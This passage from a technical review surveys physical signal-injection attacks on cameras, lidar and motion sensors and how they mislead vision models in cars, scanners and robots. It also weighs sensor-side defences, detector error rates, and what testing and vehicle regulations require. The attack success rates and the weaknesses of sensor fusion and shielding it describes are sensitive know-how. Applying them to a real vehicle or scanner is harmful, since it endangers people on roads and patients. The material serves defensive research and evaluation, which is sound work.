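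chance of hiding a sign = pⁿ,

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With ten such moments, an attack that works 90% of the time hides the sign in only 35% of approaches, while an attack that works 20% of the time creates a false sign in 89%. Memory therefore protects against brief gaps in detection but makes brief false detections more serious, which matters for laser stripes and other injected signals that vary from frame to frame.

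### Feedback from the machine's own movement

A car that steers by its camera works in a closed loop, so it can correct a brief error when the next clean frame arrives.

A lasting error has the opposite effect. If every frame makes the car appear 0.3 metres to the left of its true position, the control system, working as designed, steers right until the picture shows the car in the centre of the lane. The car is then actually 0.3 metres right of centre.

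Xiao and colleagues describe how feedback can both help and harm a system. Feedback makes a system less sensitive to noise, and flight controllers ignore most rapid, regular disturbances of their motion sensors. It also makes sensor readings partly predictable, so software can raise an alarm when a reading doesn't fit the last movement. The attacks on camera stabilisers are an example of the harm.

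Errors build up when a sensor measures a rate of change. A gyroscope with a constant error of one degree per second puts the heading off by 60 degrees after a minute, unless another sensor corrects it. In this simple case the error grows in proportion to time, although Xiao and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. A camera measures its surroundings afresh in each frame, so its errors don't have to accumulate. Feedback still offered little protection in the robot trials of *Phantom Menace*, where real interference with the cameras stopped almost every attempt.

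### When other sensors help

Combining several sensors, or sensor fusion, is the most common defence against an attack on one of them. Coloured bands in a camera's picture don't remove a pedestrian from the lidar's measurements, and sound that disturbs one motion sensor may not affect another with a different resonance. An attacker who has to deceive several sensors at once needs more equipment and has to make the false readings agree. Zhang, Luo and colleagues also cite benchmark results in which fusion made systems more robust to attacks on a single sensor.

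How much protection a second sensor gives depends on how the system combines the readings. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) distinguishes early fusion, which merges raw or lightly processed data before detecting objects, from late fusion, which compares the objects that each sensor has already detected. A late-fusion system might accept an object if either sensor reports it. An attacker would then have to deceive both sensors to hide a real object, but only one to create a false object. If the system instead requires both sensors to agree, the attacker can hide a real object by deceiving one sensor, but must deceive both to create a false one.

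Other systems give each sensor a weight that depends on its expected error. Let x₁ and x₂ be two estimates of the distance to an obstacle, and s₁ and s₂ their expected errors. A standard way to combine them is

fused distance = (x₁/s₁² + x₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²).

Suppose the true distance is 30 metres. A corrupted camera gives a reading of 40 metres, with an expected error of 4 metres, while the lidar correctly gives 30, with an expected error of 0.5. The fused result is 30.2 metres, so the false reading has little effect. If fog raises the lidar's expected error to 8 metres, the fused result becomes 38 metres, even though the lidar's reading is still right. The camera now gets most of the weight because the system still uses its usual error estimate, which is far too small under interference.

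Researchers have exploited this kind of dominance in other sensors. Xiao and colleagues describe a study of a driving system that combined satellite positioning, lidar and motion sensors. When the lidar and motion sensors were both uncertain, satellite positioning dominated, and false satellite signals could take over the result. In another study, researchers falsified a device's estimated tilt by spoofing only one of its three kinds of sensor. These examples show that fusion can fail in this way, but not how often a camera dominates in a commercial vehicle.

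There is little evidence that sensor fusion stops these attacks, or that it fails to. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on vehicle perception, published from 2019 to 2025. Only seven investigated systems with sensor fusion, and some of those attacked only one sensor. Zhang, Luo and colleagues looked at 59 attacks on object detection or localisation and found that researchers had tested only 4 of them against fusion. Many authors recommend fusion as a defence without checking whether it would stop the attack they demonstrate.

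Khan and colleagues then simulated an attack of their own on both a camera and lidar. They inserted false image patches and lidar points into the data in software, and so assumed that an attacker can produce both and make them match. The simulation supports the idea that fusion can accept false evidence when its sensors agree. They also describe the attack as a practical threat, but the simulation doesn't support this because they did not test whether anyone could aim the signals at a moving vehicle and time them correctly.

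Some interference can also reach several sensors at once. Xiao and colleagues note that adding sensors doesn't help against a signal that travels along cables to all of them.

### Injection into lidar

Lidar is often expected to catch a camera's mistakes, but it can be attacked too. *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* reported in 2015 that inexpensive, widely available hardware could blind a vehicle camera and create false lidar readings in a laboratory. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds* reported on a later study in which researchers from the University of California and Japan's Keio University tested nine popular lidar systems.

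In that study, the researchers could inject false objects of a chosen shape only into first-generation lidars, according to Brian Bell's University of California article about it. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses and check the reflections for a recognisable pattern. The researchers could still hide five real cars from a newer system, and for a moving vehicle, missing a real car is usually more dangerous than detecting a false object.

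Radio interference can affect lidar too. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) reports three effects on a commercial unit: displaced points, missing points and a complete shutdown, from which the unit did not recover when the interference stopped. The interference reached circuits inside the lidar despite strict testing for electromagnetic compatibility. A vehicle can easily detect a shutdown and stop, but missing points are harder to recognise as a fault because an empty road also returns few reflections.

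### Tests on complete vehicles

Tests on whole vehicles are rare. Khan and colleagues found real-world testing in 15 of the 48 studies they reviewed, and fewer covered different kinds of weather. Liao and colleagues say the cost and complexity of the equipment are an obstacle to physical experiments with electromagnetic interference.

The broadest test of commercial cars used printed patches rather than injected signals. Wang and colleagues tried to hide stop signs and 25-mph speed-limit signs from four popular car models. Of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack they tested, 28 had no effect, for an overall success rate of 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Yet one attack that had succeeded less than 20% of the time in its original paper worked every time against one function of a commercial system. A low average across vehicles therefore does not rule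 out a serious weakness in one of them.

The evidence on commercial cars is weaker for injected signals. Domeke and colleagues tested a driver-assistance system with pulsed light, but only in a parked car. *TwinIR* (2026) describes infrared light aimed at the cameras of a research vehicle moving at up to 10 km/h. The vehicle's computer only recorded the images, so the driving software could not correct any error the attack caused or make it worse.

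Lidar research has gone furthest in testing attacks at realistic driving speeds. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey, called one lidar attack highly impractical on real roads because the attacker would have to keep aiming precisely at a moving sensor. Earlier physical tests had used targets moving at up to 5 km/h and up to 15 metres away. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a system that aimed automatically and tested it on a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h, starting from 110 metres away. One method removed objects with a success rate of at least 96% until the vehicle was 20 metres away, which they took as its braking distance.

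They also attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle failed to detect a mock-up of a car in its path and hit it. This is direct evidence that a sensor attack can cause a collision, but the researchers ran the object-removal test at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road, to avoid damage and injury. They tested high speed and automated driving separately. Their threat model also assumes a straight, flat road and a known sensor height.

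Attacks on lidar can also corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane, in experiments with ground vehicles and three common localisation methods. An uncorrected error of that size could send a vehicle off the road.

These results weaken the general argument that nobody could aim at a sensor on a fast-moving vehicle, but they don't apply directly to cameras, because lidar and cameras respond to different signals.

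### Barcode readers, microscopes and other scanners

Fixed scanners carry different risks from vehicles, and they often depend on a single image sensor. In barcode tests by Köhler and colleagues, faint noise stopped the software from finding most codes. In a warehouse, a failed reading would normally delay a parcel until someone scanned it again or typed in the number. A false reading is worse because the system may act on it without detecting the error. Ren and colleagues showed that false readings are possible by injecting complete QR codes into a CCD camera's picture.

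For medical images, the closest evidence comes from Ren and colleagues' cancer and microscope tests, which did not measure pathologists' diagnoses. Even medical devices that produce no images can be vulnerable. Xiao and colleagues list an attack that used light to saturate an optical sensor in an infusion pump.

Neither CCD study tested baggage scanners, document scanners, or CT or MRI machines, so the results can't simply be applied to these machines. A baggage scanner measures X-rays and a CT machine calculates its picture from many separate measurements, so interference could produce quite different errors. A flatbed document scanner builds up the page line by line, so interference could plausibly cause stripes, but the scanner's vulnerability would depend on its circuits and shielding. Kamal and colleagues used a document scanner in their ballot experiment but did not inject any signals.

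A scanner stays in one place, so an attacker doesn't have to follow a moving target and may be able to study the same machine for weeks. But a fixed location is also easier to protect, and a hospital laboratory or the staff side of a security checkpoint usually has controlled access. Since most radiated electromagnetic attacks worked only at short range, the attacker would often have to be an employee, a visitor or someone who could leave a device nearby. Controlled access offers less protection against interference that arrives along a cable.

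Scanner operators also usually have more time. They can stop and take another picture, while a car at 60 km/h covers almost 17 metres in a second. Repeating the scan helps if the interference is brief or the second picture comes from another machine. If the same interference continues, both pictures may contain the same error.

A person who checks the images provides some protection, but how much depends on which images they see. If software screens the images and passes on only the suspicious ones, the person can reject a false alarm but will never see an image from which interference has removed the warning signs. If the person examines every image, a coloured band may prompt a new scan, but a well-matched false detail may escape notice, as many did in Ren and colleagues' test of human observers.

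## Defences in the sensor, and what they leave to the model

Defences inside a camera either keep interference out of its circuits or raise an alarm when it gets in. They work best against radio interference. A detector published in September 2026 caught more than 95% of attacked frames on each of four CMOS sensors, although it would also flag roughly 1,000 to 4,500 normal frames an hour. Light that enters through the lens is harder to defend against, and an alarm can't restore a picture that interference has spoiled.

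### Why compatibility testing has not been enough

Most electronic products must meet rules on electromagnetic compatibility (EMC). EMC tests check that a device doesn't emit too much interference and keeps working when it receives a specified amount. Researchers have still disturbed many products that meet these rules, including the lidar in *PhantomLiDAR*.

Jiang and colleagues, whose survey for the 2026 USENIX Security conference covers more than 80 papers on intentional electromagnetic interference, call it a myth that these products were badly built. EMC engineers weigh protection against cost, size and performance, so they leave some parts of a circuit less protected than others. This is reasonable for accidental interference, which hits a weak spot only by chance, but an attacker can look for weak spots.

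Passing an EMC test, like passing a digital robustness test, is therefore weak evidence about disturbances the test didn't cover. Jiang and colleagues also point out that low-power electronics run at lower voltages, so a smaller disturbance can change a reading.

Research on defences has lagged behind research on attacks. More than 70 papers on attacks appeared between 2013 and 2025, and many of them end with a short list of untested countermeasures. Jiang and colleagues rated how well the main proposals would withstand a determined attacker. "Low" means a stronger or better-aimed source is enough to defeat the defence, "moderate" means the attacker also needs more knowledge and finer control, and "high" means the defence removes the weakness.

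| Defence | How it works | Rated robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding | Conductive material reflects or absorbs the energy | Low |
| Low-pass filter | A circuit weakens fast changes in voltage | Low |
| Balanced wiring | Interference that affects two wires equally cancels out | Moderate |
| Optical fibre | Light replaces electricity on the data link | High |
| Unpredictable sampling | The sensor varies when it takes its measurements | Moderate |
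| Reference circuit | A spare conductor or component reveals the interference | Moderate |
| Anomaly detection | Software looks for readings that don't fit | High |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements. The rating for anomaly detection seems too high by the survey's own definition, because an alarm does not remove the weakness.

### Shielding and filtering

Engineers measure a shield's effect in decibels, and every 10 decibels cuts the power that gets through by a factor of ten. With a 40-decibel shield, an attacker would need 10,000 times as much power to achieve the same result. Jiang and colleagues use this example to explain the low rating.

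A shield can be more useful than its rating suggests. In the simplest case, the power that reaches the sensor falls with the square of the distance from the source, so a shield that cuts this power by a factor of 10,000 has the same effect as moving the source 100 times further away. Interference that worked from one metre would then work only from one centimetre. Most published radio attacks on sensors already needed a short range, so a good shield could make many of them impractical.

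A shield can't completely enclose a camera, because the camera needs an opening for the lens and usually another for a cable. Interference carried by the cable also bypasses the shield. Shielding adds weight and cost, which matter more for a phone or a drone than for a microscope.

A low-pass filter in front of the ADC lets slow changes in voltage through and weakens fast ones. For the simplest kind of filter, the share of a wave's amplitude that gets through is

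1 / √(1 + (f / f_c)²),

where f is the frequency of the wave and f_c is the filter's cut-off frequency. At ten times the cut-off, about 10% remains. The filter can't remove interference that changes as slowly as the picture signal without also removing detail from the picture. It also does nothing for the link after the ADC, where interference can make a CMOS camera lose whole rows.

Optical fibre would protect that link, since it has no metal conductor to pick up radio waves. The circuits at either end would still be vulnerable, and manufacturers would have to redesign the camera to use fibre.

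Other materials can block ultrasound and unwanted light, and Xiao and colleagues include such barriers in their 2026 survey of sensor weaknesses. A sound barrier can surround a motion sensor, but a camera has to let in visible light, so it has no comparable protection against a visible laser aimed at its lens.

### Less predictable readout

A rolling shutter reads its rows in a fixed order, so a short flash leaves a stripe. One proposed defence is to read the rows in random order. Suppose a flash brightens ten rows. In the usual order these might be rows 401 to 410, which form a solid band. In random order they could be rows 17, 233, 806 and seven others, so the picture would have ten thin lines in places the attacker didn't choose.

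This defence rearranges the disturbance without making it smaller. If each row brightens by the same amount with or without the defence, the L2 and L-infinity norms of the change are identical. Thin scattered lines may do less harm to an object detector than a band across a vehicle, but they could also break up small details. Moving objects would also get ragged edges, because neighbouring rows would record different moments.

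A sensor can also sample a voltage at irregular intervals. Regular sampling can turn a fast wave into a slow, plausible change through aliasing. Irregular samples fall at unpredictable points on the wave, so the result looks more like noise.

Xiao and colleagues rate randomisation of this kind as cheap to deploy. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a way to downgrade an attack from one that produces a chosen result to one that only disrupts. How much that helps depends on the task. In the barcode experiments with CCD cameras, random noise alone stopped the software from finding most codes.

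### Readings with a known correct value

A camera can separate interference from light only if the amount of light is already known. A pixel that receives no light, for example, should record only ordinary noise, so any signal beyond that must have another cause.

One defence uses a dummy sensor, a circuit that picks up interference as the real sensor does but doesn't respond to the quantity being measured. If the dummy gives a reading, something has disturbed it. Jiang and colleagues cite another method that switches a sensor on and off in a secret pattern, which the system can then look for in the readings.

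Dummy circuits suit simple sensors such as thermometers and microphones. Zhang and colleagues explain in their 2026 detection paper that these circuits suit cameras badly, because a camera has millions of pixels and a second chip would have to react to interference in almost exactly the same way. Small differences in layout or filtering could make the dummy react when the camera is unaffected, or fail to react when the camera is disturbed.

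In many image sensors, the covered pixels that set the black level (optically black pixels) provide a better reference. They sit on the same chip and in the same rows as the pixels that form the picture, and send their values over the same link. Zhang and colleagues' detector monitors these pixels without altering the picture.

### The threshold rule

Let K be the reading of a black pixel. Without an attack, K equals the noise n. If interference adds an amount δ (delta), then K = n + δ. The detector compares the reading with a threshold θ (theta):

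- if K > θ, it reports an attack;
- if K ≤ θ, it doesn't.

To choose θ, an engineer needs to know how the noise normally behaves. Let N(x) be the probability that the noise is at most x, and let ε be the acceptable chance of a false alarm. The threshold should satisfy

N(θ) = 1 − ε.

The published formula instead sets N(θ) equal to ε. With a small ε, that would flag almost every clean reading, so it appears to be a mistake.

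On the sensor that Zhang and colleagues studied most closely, clean black pixels averaged about 16 on the raw scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The best threshold for single readings was 21.7, almost four standard deviations above the average. It has to be that high because one reading above the threshold flags the frame, and this sensor has 1,944 rows. If the rows are independent and no more than 2.7% of clean frames should cause an alarm, each row may exceed the threshold in only about one of every 70,000 clean frames.

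The researchers also tried summary measures of all the black pixels in a frame and found that the standard deviation worked best. Four readings of 15, 16, 17 and 16 have a standard deviation of 0.7. If interference raises the last reading to 96, the standard deviation rises to 34.6. The average changes much less when only a few of many pixels are affected. Across all the test images, interference raised the average from 15.9 to 23.8 and the standard deviation from 1.5 to 40.4.

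### Results on four sensors

A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of attacked frames that the detector catches against the share of clean frames that it wrongly flags, for every threshold. The area under the curve, or ROC-AUC, is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked frame scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half.

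The equal error rate is the detector's error rate at the point on the curve where it misses the same share of attacked frames as it wrongly flags of clean frames. Zhang and colleagues report both measures for the rule based on the standard deviation.

| Sensor | Columns of black pixels | ROC-AUC | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OV5647 | 16 | 0.996 | 2.7% |
| IMX219 | 16 | 0.980 | 4.2% |
| IMX708 | 4 | 0.992 | 0.9% |
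| IMX378 | 4 | 0.991 | 1.2% |

The OV5647 sensor has the highest ROC-AUC but only the third-lowest equal error rate. For a product that runs at one fixed threshold, the error rates at that threshold matter more than the area under the whole curve.

The detector took 0.135 milliseconds per frame on a small hobbyist computer, while a neural network that did the same job almost perfectly took 100 to 200 milliseconds. At 30 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, so the network would fall behind.

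Temperature is a concern because heat adds noise to black pixels. Zhang and colleagues put the sensor in a water bath and found the clean readings stayed stable between 14 and 50 °C. A camera behind a windscreen in strong sunlight may get hotter than that. The threshold also differs between sensors, from about 3.0 to 5.8, so each sensor model needs its own calibration.

Two features of the experiment may make the results look better than they would be in a product. The researchers chose each threshold to produce the equal error rate in the test itself, and a threshold fixed in advance could do worse on new frames. Because most commercial sensors don't give users access to their black pixels, the researchers also had to imitate them by covering ordinary pixels with opaque material and using their raw values.

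Using a covered sensor to imitate black pixels is reasonable, since the light shield is the only structural difference between black pixels and ordinary ones. But real black pixels share a chip with pixels that may be facing the sun, and a covered sensor can't show whether a very bright scene would affect them. Zhang and colleagues say a leading sensor manufacturer and a vendor confirmed that the method is feasible to deploy. A test with the manufacturer's own black pixels would be stronger evidence.

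### The chance of going unnoticed

Interference that damages a picture usually affects many rows, and each row gives the detector another chance to notice it. For a single row, the chance that the reading stays at or below the threshold is N(θ − δ). If the interference affects r rows and the rows are independent, the chance that it goes unnoticed in all of them is

(N(θ − δ))^r.

Suppose the chance is 0.9 for one row. Over 10 rows it falls to about 35%, and over 50 rows to

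0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%.

A rule that usually fails on a single row can therefore still catch nearly every attack that affects 50.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, however, because a single disturbance may affect all the rows even though their noise is separate. If it reaches the black pixels in every row or misses them in every row, the 50 rows amount to one chance and the probability stays at 90%. The true figure probably lies between these extremes. The formula also applies to the rule for single readings, not to the standard deviation, so it doesn't explain the error rates in the table.

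### The cost of false alarms

An error rate of 2.7% sounds low, but a camera produces many frames. At 30 frames per second there are 108,000 frames in an hour, and the number of clean frames that the detector would flag is

108,000 × 0.027 ≈ 2,900.

At the lowest error rate in the table, 0.9%, it would still flag about 970 an hour.

Almost all alarms would be false if attacks are rare. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is under attack, the detector catches 97.3% of those frames, and it wrongly flags 2.7% of the others. The share of flagged frames that are really under attack is

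(0.0001 × 0.973) / (0.0001 × 0.973 + 0.9999 × 0.027) ≈ 0.36%,

or about one in 280. A car that braked at every alarm would be unusable.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a majority vote over several frames to suppress isolated false alarms. For example, a system could divide the video into groups of five frames and raise an alarm only if the detector flags at least three of them. If errors are independent, this leaves about four false alarms an hour. Each group takes a sixth of a second, during which a car at 60 km/h travels almost three metres.

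The researchers calculate a probability of about 9 in 10⁴⁸ for 30 false alarms in a row, or for 30 missed frames in a row. They again assume that frames are independent, but a power supply fault or an overheated sensor could disturb the black pixels for minutes, and an attack that the detector misses in one frame may look much the same in the next. Long recordings from cameras in ordinary use would give a better estimate. An engineer could also set the threshold higher than the one that gives the equal error rate, which would reduce false alarms but increase missed frames.

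### Checks on the data, the picture and other signals

An error check on the pixel values can reveal data corrupted on the cable, but not interference that entered earlier. If interference alters a pixel's signal so that it is digitised as 180 instead of 120, the camera computes a valid check for 180. Zhang and colleagues note in their 2025 rainbow study that such attacks don't trigger conventional digital integrity checks.

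Anomaly detection works on the picture or on the readings over time. This is difficult because most changes in a picture have innocent causes, such as a shadow or a passing lorry. Black pixels avoid this problem because their readings don't depend on the scene.

A consistency check compares the picture with another source of information. Suppose a car travels at 60 km/h and its camera records 30 frames per second. The car moves about 0.56 metres between frames, so the distance to a parked vehicle straight ahead should shrink by about that much. If the camera's estimate jumps from 30 to 40 metres between two frames, the wheel-speed sensor is enough to show that one of the readings is wrong. Wheel-speed sensors, lidar and radar can't detect the colour of a traffic light, so they can't be used to check the camera's reading of it.

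Robots allow a similar comparison. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Li and Xu (2026) compare a robot arm's position measured by its joint sensors with its position estimated from the model's visual features. They designed the method to defend against adversarial patches and did not test it on injected signals.

Extra sensors make such checks possible but are expensive. Xiao and colleagues give redundant sensors their highest score for cost, maintenance and impact on usability. They propose a cheaper version for motion sensors that puts several moving parts with different resonant frequencies inside one accelerometer. Sound that shakes one part would probably leave another unaffected. This could protect an image stabiliser from false readings, although nobody appears to have tested it in a camera.

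### What still reaches the model

The defences differ in which kinds of interference they cover and in what they do to the picture.

| Source of the damage | What a sensor-side defence can do | What may still reach the model |
|---|---|---|
| Radio waves and a CMOS camera | Weaken the signal and flag most damaged frames | Gaps in the video and a few damaged frames |
| Radio waves and a CCD camera | Weaken the signal | Noise or recognisable false details |
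| Sound | Block it or compare several motion sensors | Blur or a sudden change of view |
| Flickering light | Scatter the stripes by changing the row order | Thin bright lines |
| Strong light into the lens | Report that pixels are saturated | White areas without detail |
| A printed patch in the scene | Nothing, because the camera records it correctly | The whole patch |

The black-pixel detector applies only to the first row of this table. Covered pixels receive no light, so neither a laser nor sound that moves the lens changes their readings. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method may not apply directly to CCDs, where interference can affect individual pixels rather than whole rows.

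Even where the detector works, it only labels a frame as suspicious, and the system then has to decide what to do with it. Discarding the frame prevents the model from misreading it, but persistent interference would then leave the model with no new images. This protects the system's integrity but reduces its availability. A warehouse scanner can wait for the interference to stop, but a moving car has to rely on its other sensors, slow down or act on an old view of the road.

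The detector also misses some frames. At a miss rate of 2.7%, slightly less than one damaged frame per second would get through at 30 frames per second. An object tracker would usually ignore a single missed detection, but a traffic-sign system that remembers a sign after one detection might act on a false one. Training on damaged images may help the model with these frames, but it can't recover detail removed by saturation or a lost row. Even with a well-protected sensor, the model therefore still has to handle gaps, blur and glare.

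## Should robustness evaluations include this channel?

Every robustness evaluation of a camera-based model should at least state whether it covers signal injection, but it needs tests with real interference only if it makes a claim about a complete product. Current rules mostly treat attacks on sensors and attacks on models separately. The EU AI Act mentions adversarial examples but not interference with sensors. The UN's cybersecurity regulation for vehicles does mention such interference, but it doesn't mention machine learning.

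### The attacker chooses the channel

People who read that a car's object detector is "robust" will probably assume this applies to the car on the road. An attacker there can use whichever channel works best, so the claim should cover every channel an attacker could realistically use. NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), voluntary guidance from the US road safety agency, makes the similar point about suppliers that a system is only as secure as its weakest link.

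Suppose a detector gives the right answer on 75% of images under the worst small pixel change and on 40% under coloured bands. If an attacker can use either method, the detector's accuracy is at most 40%, and it could be as low as 15% if no image is vulnerable to both. The 75% figure would be correct for the digital test but would overstate how well the car's detector resists this attacker.

One objection is that the same argument would apply to an attacker who paints over the lens or cuts the cable, and no evaluation can cover everything. Carlini and colleagues' demand for a stated threat model partly answers this, because it lets evaluators leave out an attack as long as they say so. Injection also has a better claim to inclusion than a painted lens, because a camera under interference may keep delivering plausible pictures, while a blocked one is easy to notice.

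### A fault the model can't repair

Some engineers would reply that the hardware is at fault, and that a model can't recover information the sensor never delivered. If a saturated frame looks the same with or without a pedestrian, and both scenes are equally common, no model can be right more than half the time. A test on such frames therefore measures the camera, and it may even give a high score to a model that always reports an empty street, if few of the test scenes include pedestrians.

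This argument is decisive for saturated pixels, but many injected frames keep most of their information. In Fitzsimmons and Czajka's smartphone experiment, two face matchers made no errors under interference that made another matcher fail every time. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation study, training on images with coloured bands improved all three detectors. The same hardware fault can therefore degrade one model's results much more than another's.

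Some model responses are also better than others when a frame is too damaged for anyone to read. Suppose two models each find 60% of the pedestrians in a set of damaged frames. For the rest, one model outputs "uncertain" and the other outputs "clear road". The car can slow down in response to the first output. An evaluation that counts only correct answers would score the two models equally, so evaluations should record wrong answers and "uncertain" outputs separately.

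### Whether the car stops

A model's score is a poor guide to whether the vehicle or scanner fails safely, which is what matters in the end. Shen and colleagues found that results for a stop-sign detector often contradicted results for the whole driving system. NHTSA wants vehicles to act safely even when an attack succeeds. On this view, evaluators should apply interference to the finished product and ignore the model's separate score, because the other sensors, the tracker and the brakes all affect the outcome.

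A company may sell its detector to several manufacturers and never see the finished cars. Weaknesses found in a test at the end of development are also expensive to fix, and the test may not show which part caused a failure.

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte, Rateike and Finck point out that the Act's duties apply to whole systems, which can include sensors, while machine-learning researchers mostly test models. They argue that the law requires assessing each component and then judging the system on the combined results.

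Testing a camera and a detector separately can miss failures that depend on both. The camera might pass a compatibility test because it keeps delivering frames, and the detector might pass a digital test on clean recordings. Together they could still miss a car when interference discolours the picture, because neither test gives the detector the camera's damaged output. Testing the detector on damaged frames fills part of this gap and can be done before a complete product exists.

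### Too early for a pass mark

The case for waiting is that many attacks are still impractical, their effects differ between cameras, and researchers have not agreed on a set of perturbations to test. An early benchmark could do harm if developers trained their models on one camera's purple bands and reached high scores that are a poor guide to performance on other cameras. The robot trials in *Phantom Menace* support this concern, because models that did well under simulated interference mostly failed under real interference.

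Attackers also have easier methods. NIST reports that ID.me, an identity verification service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people in the second half of 2020. There is no comparable record of signal injection attacks, so an evaluator with a small budget could reasonably start with masks and photographs.

However, evaluators have never waited for a realistic perturbation set before running digital tests. The usual perturbation limit of 8/255, for example, is a convention rather than a measurement of what attackers can do. Cars also stay in use for many years, and attack equipment may become smaller and cheaper in that time. The arguments for waiting are convincing reasons not to set a compulsory pass mark yet, but weak reasons to put off exploratory tests. They give no reason to leave injection out of an evaluation's statement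 of scope.

### Three levels of requirement

A requirement to consider injection could mean three quite different things.

| Requirement | What the evaluator does | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of scope | States that the tests leave out injected signals | A correct reading of the digital score |
| Recorded or simulated damage | Runs the model on damaged frames | Comparisons between models for those kinds of damage |
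| Bench test of the complete product | Applies real interference in a laboratory | Conclusions about that product under those signals |

A statement of scope takes little effort to write, but it can become a standard disclaimer. If every developer excludes signal injection, nobody tests it. The statement is more useful if developers list the excluded signals and specify who still needs to test them.

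Tests on damaged frames suit model developers, who rarely have the equipment to produce interference. Evaluators should give more weight to failures on recorded frames than on simulated ones, because a real camera produced the recorded frames. They should also keep at least one kind of damage out of the training data and report results for each kind separately, because an average can hide a failure. For example, a detector that finds 95% of vehicles under each of four kinds of damage and 20% under a fifth averages 80%.

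Bench tests require many trials. Even if a car responds safely every time, the evaluator needs 299 independent trials to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Thirty safe trials would show only that the rate is below about 10%. Testing five signals on each of four camera models to the 1% level would take almost 6,000 trials, and an attacker could still look for other signals.

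The requirement should therefore depend on the claim. A researcher who publishes a robust accuracy figure for stored images needs only the statement of scope. A company that sells a detector for use in cars should also test it on damaged frames. A manufacturer that claims its car withstands attacks on its cameras should test the car itself.

### Rules for vehicles

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes technical regulations for vehicles. In countries that apply them, an authority checks a new type of vehicle before approving it.

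UNECE's *Regulation No 10* (2012) covers electromagnetic compatibility. According to the text in Lexaris, a collection of legal documents, this includes the immunity of vehicle controls to disturbances that arrive through the air or along wires. The regulation is therefore relevant to radio interference but not to sound or lasers, and a pass is only weak evidence of protection against a deliberate attack. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 10* page lists a March 2026 proposal to apply it to vehicles with automated driving systems.

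UNECE's cybersecurity regulation, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), lists deliberate interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors" as a threat. Another entry covers manipulating the information a sensor collects, and gives the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. This is close to signal injection, because the magnet makes the reading false while the gearbox runs normally.

Manufacturers have to consider every threat on the list, protect the vehicle against the risks they identify and test the protection. An authority must refuse approval if a manufacturer's risk assessment leaves out a listed threat.

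The regulation's listed protections are poorly suited to signal injection. For interference with sensors, it prescribes security controls on systems with remote access, and for manipulated sensor information, it prescribes measures against unauthorised access, but neither would stop a laser beam. Comparing different sources of information, which the regulation suggests for falsified data, would help more. If a listed protection isn't relevant or sufficient, the manufacturer has to find another, so the regulation can still cover camera attacks.

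A UNECE regulation requires vehicles to support the analysis of attempted and successful attacks, though it doesn't mention machine learning or model evasion. If manufacturers stored suspicious camera frames for this analysis, investigators could begin to learn how often injection happens.

ISO/SAE 21434, an industry standard for vehicle cybersecurity, mainly concerns process. NHTSA describes it as a consensus of experts from 82 companies and 16 nations on governance, engineering throughout a vehicle's life, and work after production. The standard requires a threat analysis and risk assessment and, on this description, covers injected signals or model evasion if the manufacturer's analysis identifies them.

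NHTSA's guidance comes closest to connecting sensor attacks with robustness tests of vision models. It recommends that manufacturers consider camera blinding, false lidar and radar signals, altered road signs, and attacks that trigger false detections by machine-learning systems. These appear in the same list, but the recommendation doesn't include testing a model on images from a disturbed camera. A separate recommendation calls for cybersecurity testing, including penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a product.

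Manufacturers would also need to check ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault in the vehicle, and ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles. UNECE cites an earlier version of ISO 21448 as an example of the risk-assessment knowledge that approval staff should have. Makers of medical scanners would need to check the US Food and Drug Administration's device cybersecurity guidance.

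### NIST's taxonomy and the EU AI Act

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning gives evaluators a common vocabulary but imposes no requirements. Signal injection fits its definition of evasion, which is an attack on a finished model by someone who can alter the data the model receives. But the section on physical evasion gives printed eyeglass frames and stickers on road signs as examples, and these change the scene, not the camera's response to it. NIST also leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, so an attack through a camera's cable could be missing from both kinds of taxonomy.

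Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires technical measures for high-risk AI systems to address, where appropriate, attacks including "adversarial examples or model evasion". It doesn't mention sensor interference, but it also requires these systems to withstand outsiders who exploit "system vulnerabilities", a phrase broad enough to include a camera's response to radio waves or light.

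Nolte and colleagues suggest testing whether a vulnerability is specific to AI by imagining that the AI model is replaced with software that follows fixed rules written by people. If the vulnerability disappears, it is AI-specific. Under this test, glare that hides a pedestrian is an ordinary system vulnerability, because rule-based software couldn't see the pedestrian either. *CamPI* optimises its stripes against vision models, so they might not affect rule-based software and could count as AI-specific. Two signals that enter the same camera could therefore fall under different parts of Article 15.

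Nolte and colleagues also read the Act as treating unintended disturbances as a matter of robustness and deliberate ones as a matter of cybersecurity. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against unintended disturbances but only "resilient" against deliberate ones. Purple stripes from a faulty cable would then fall under a slightly stricter standard than identical stripes from an attacker. Testing a model on striped frames could provide evidence for both standards.

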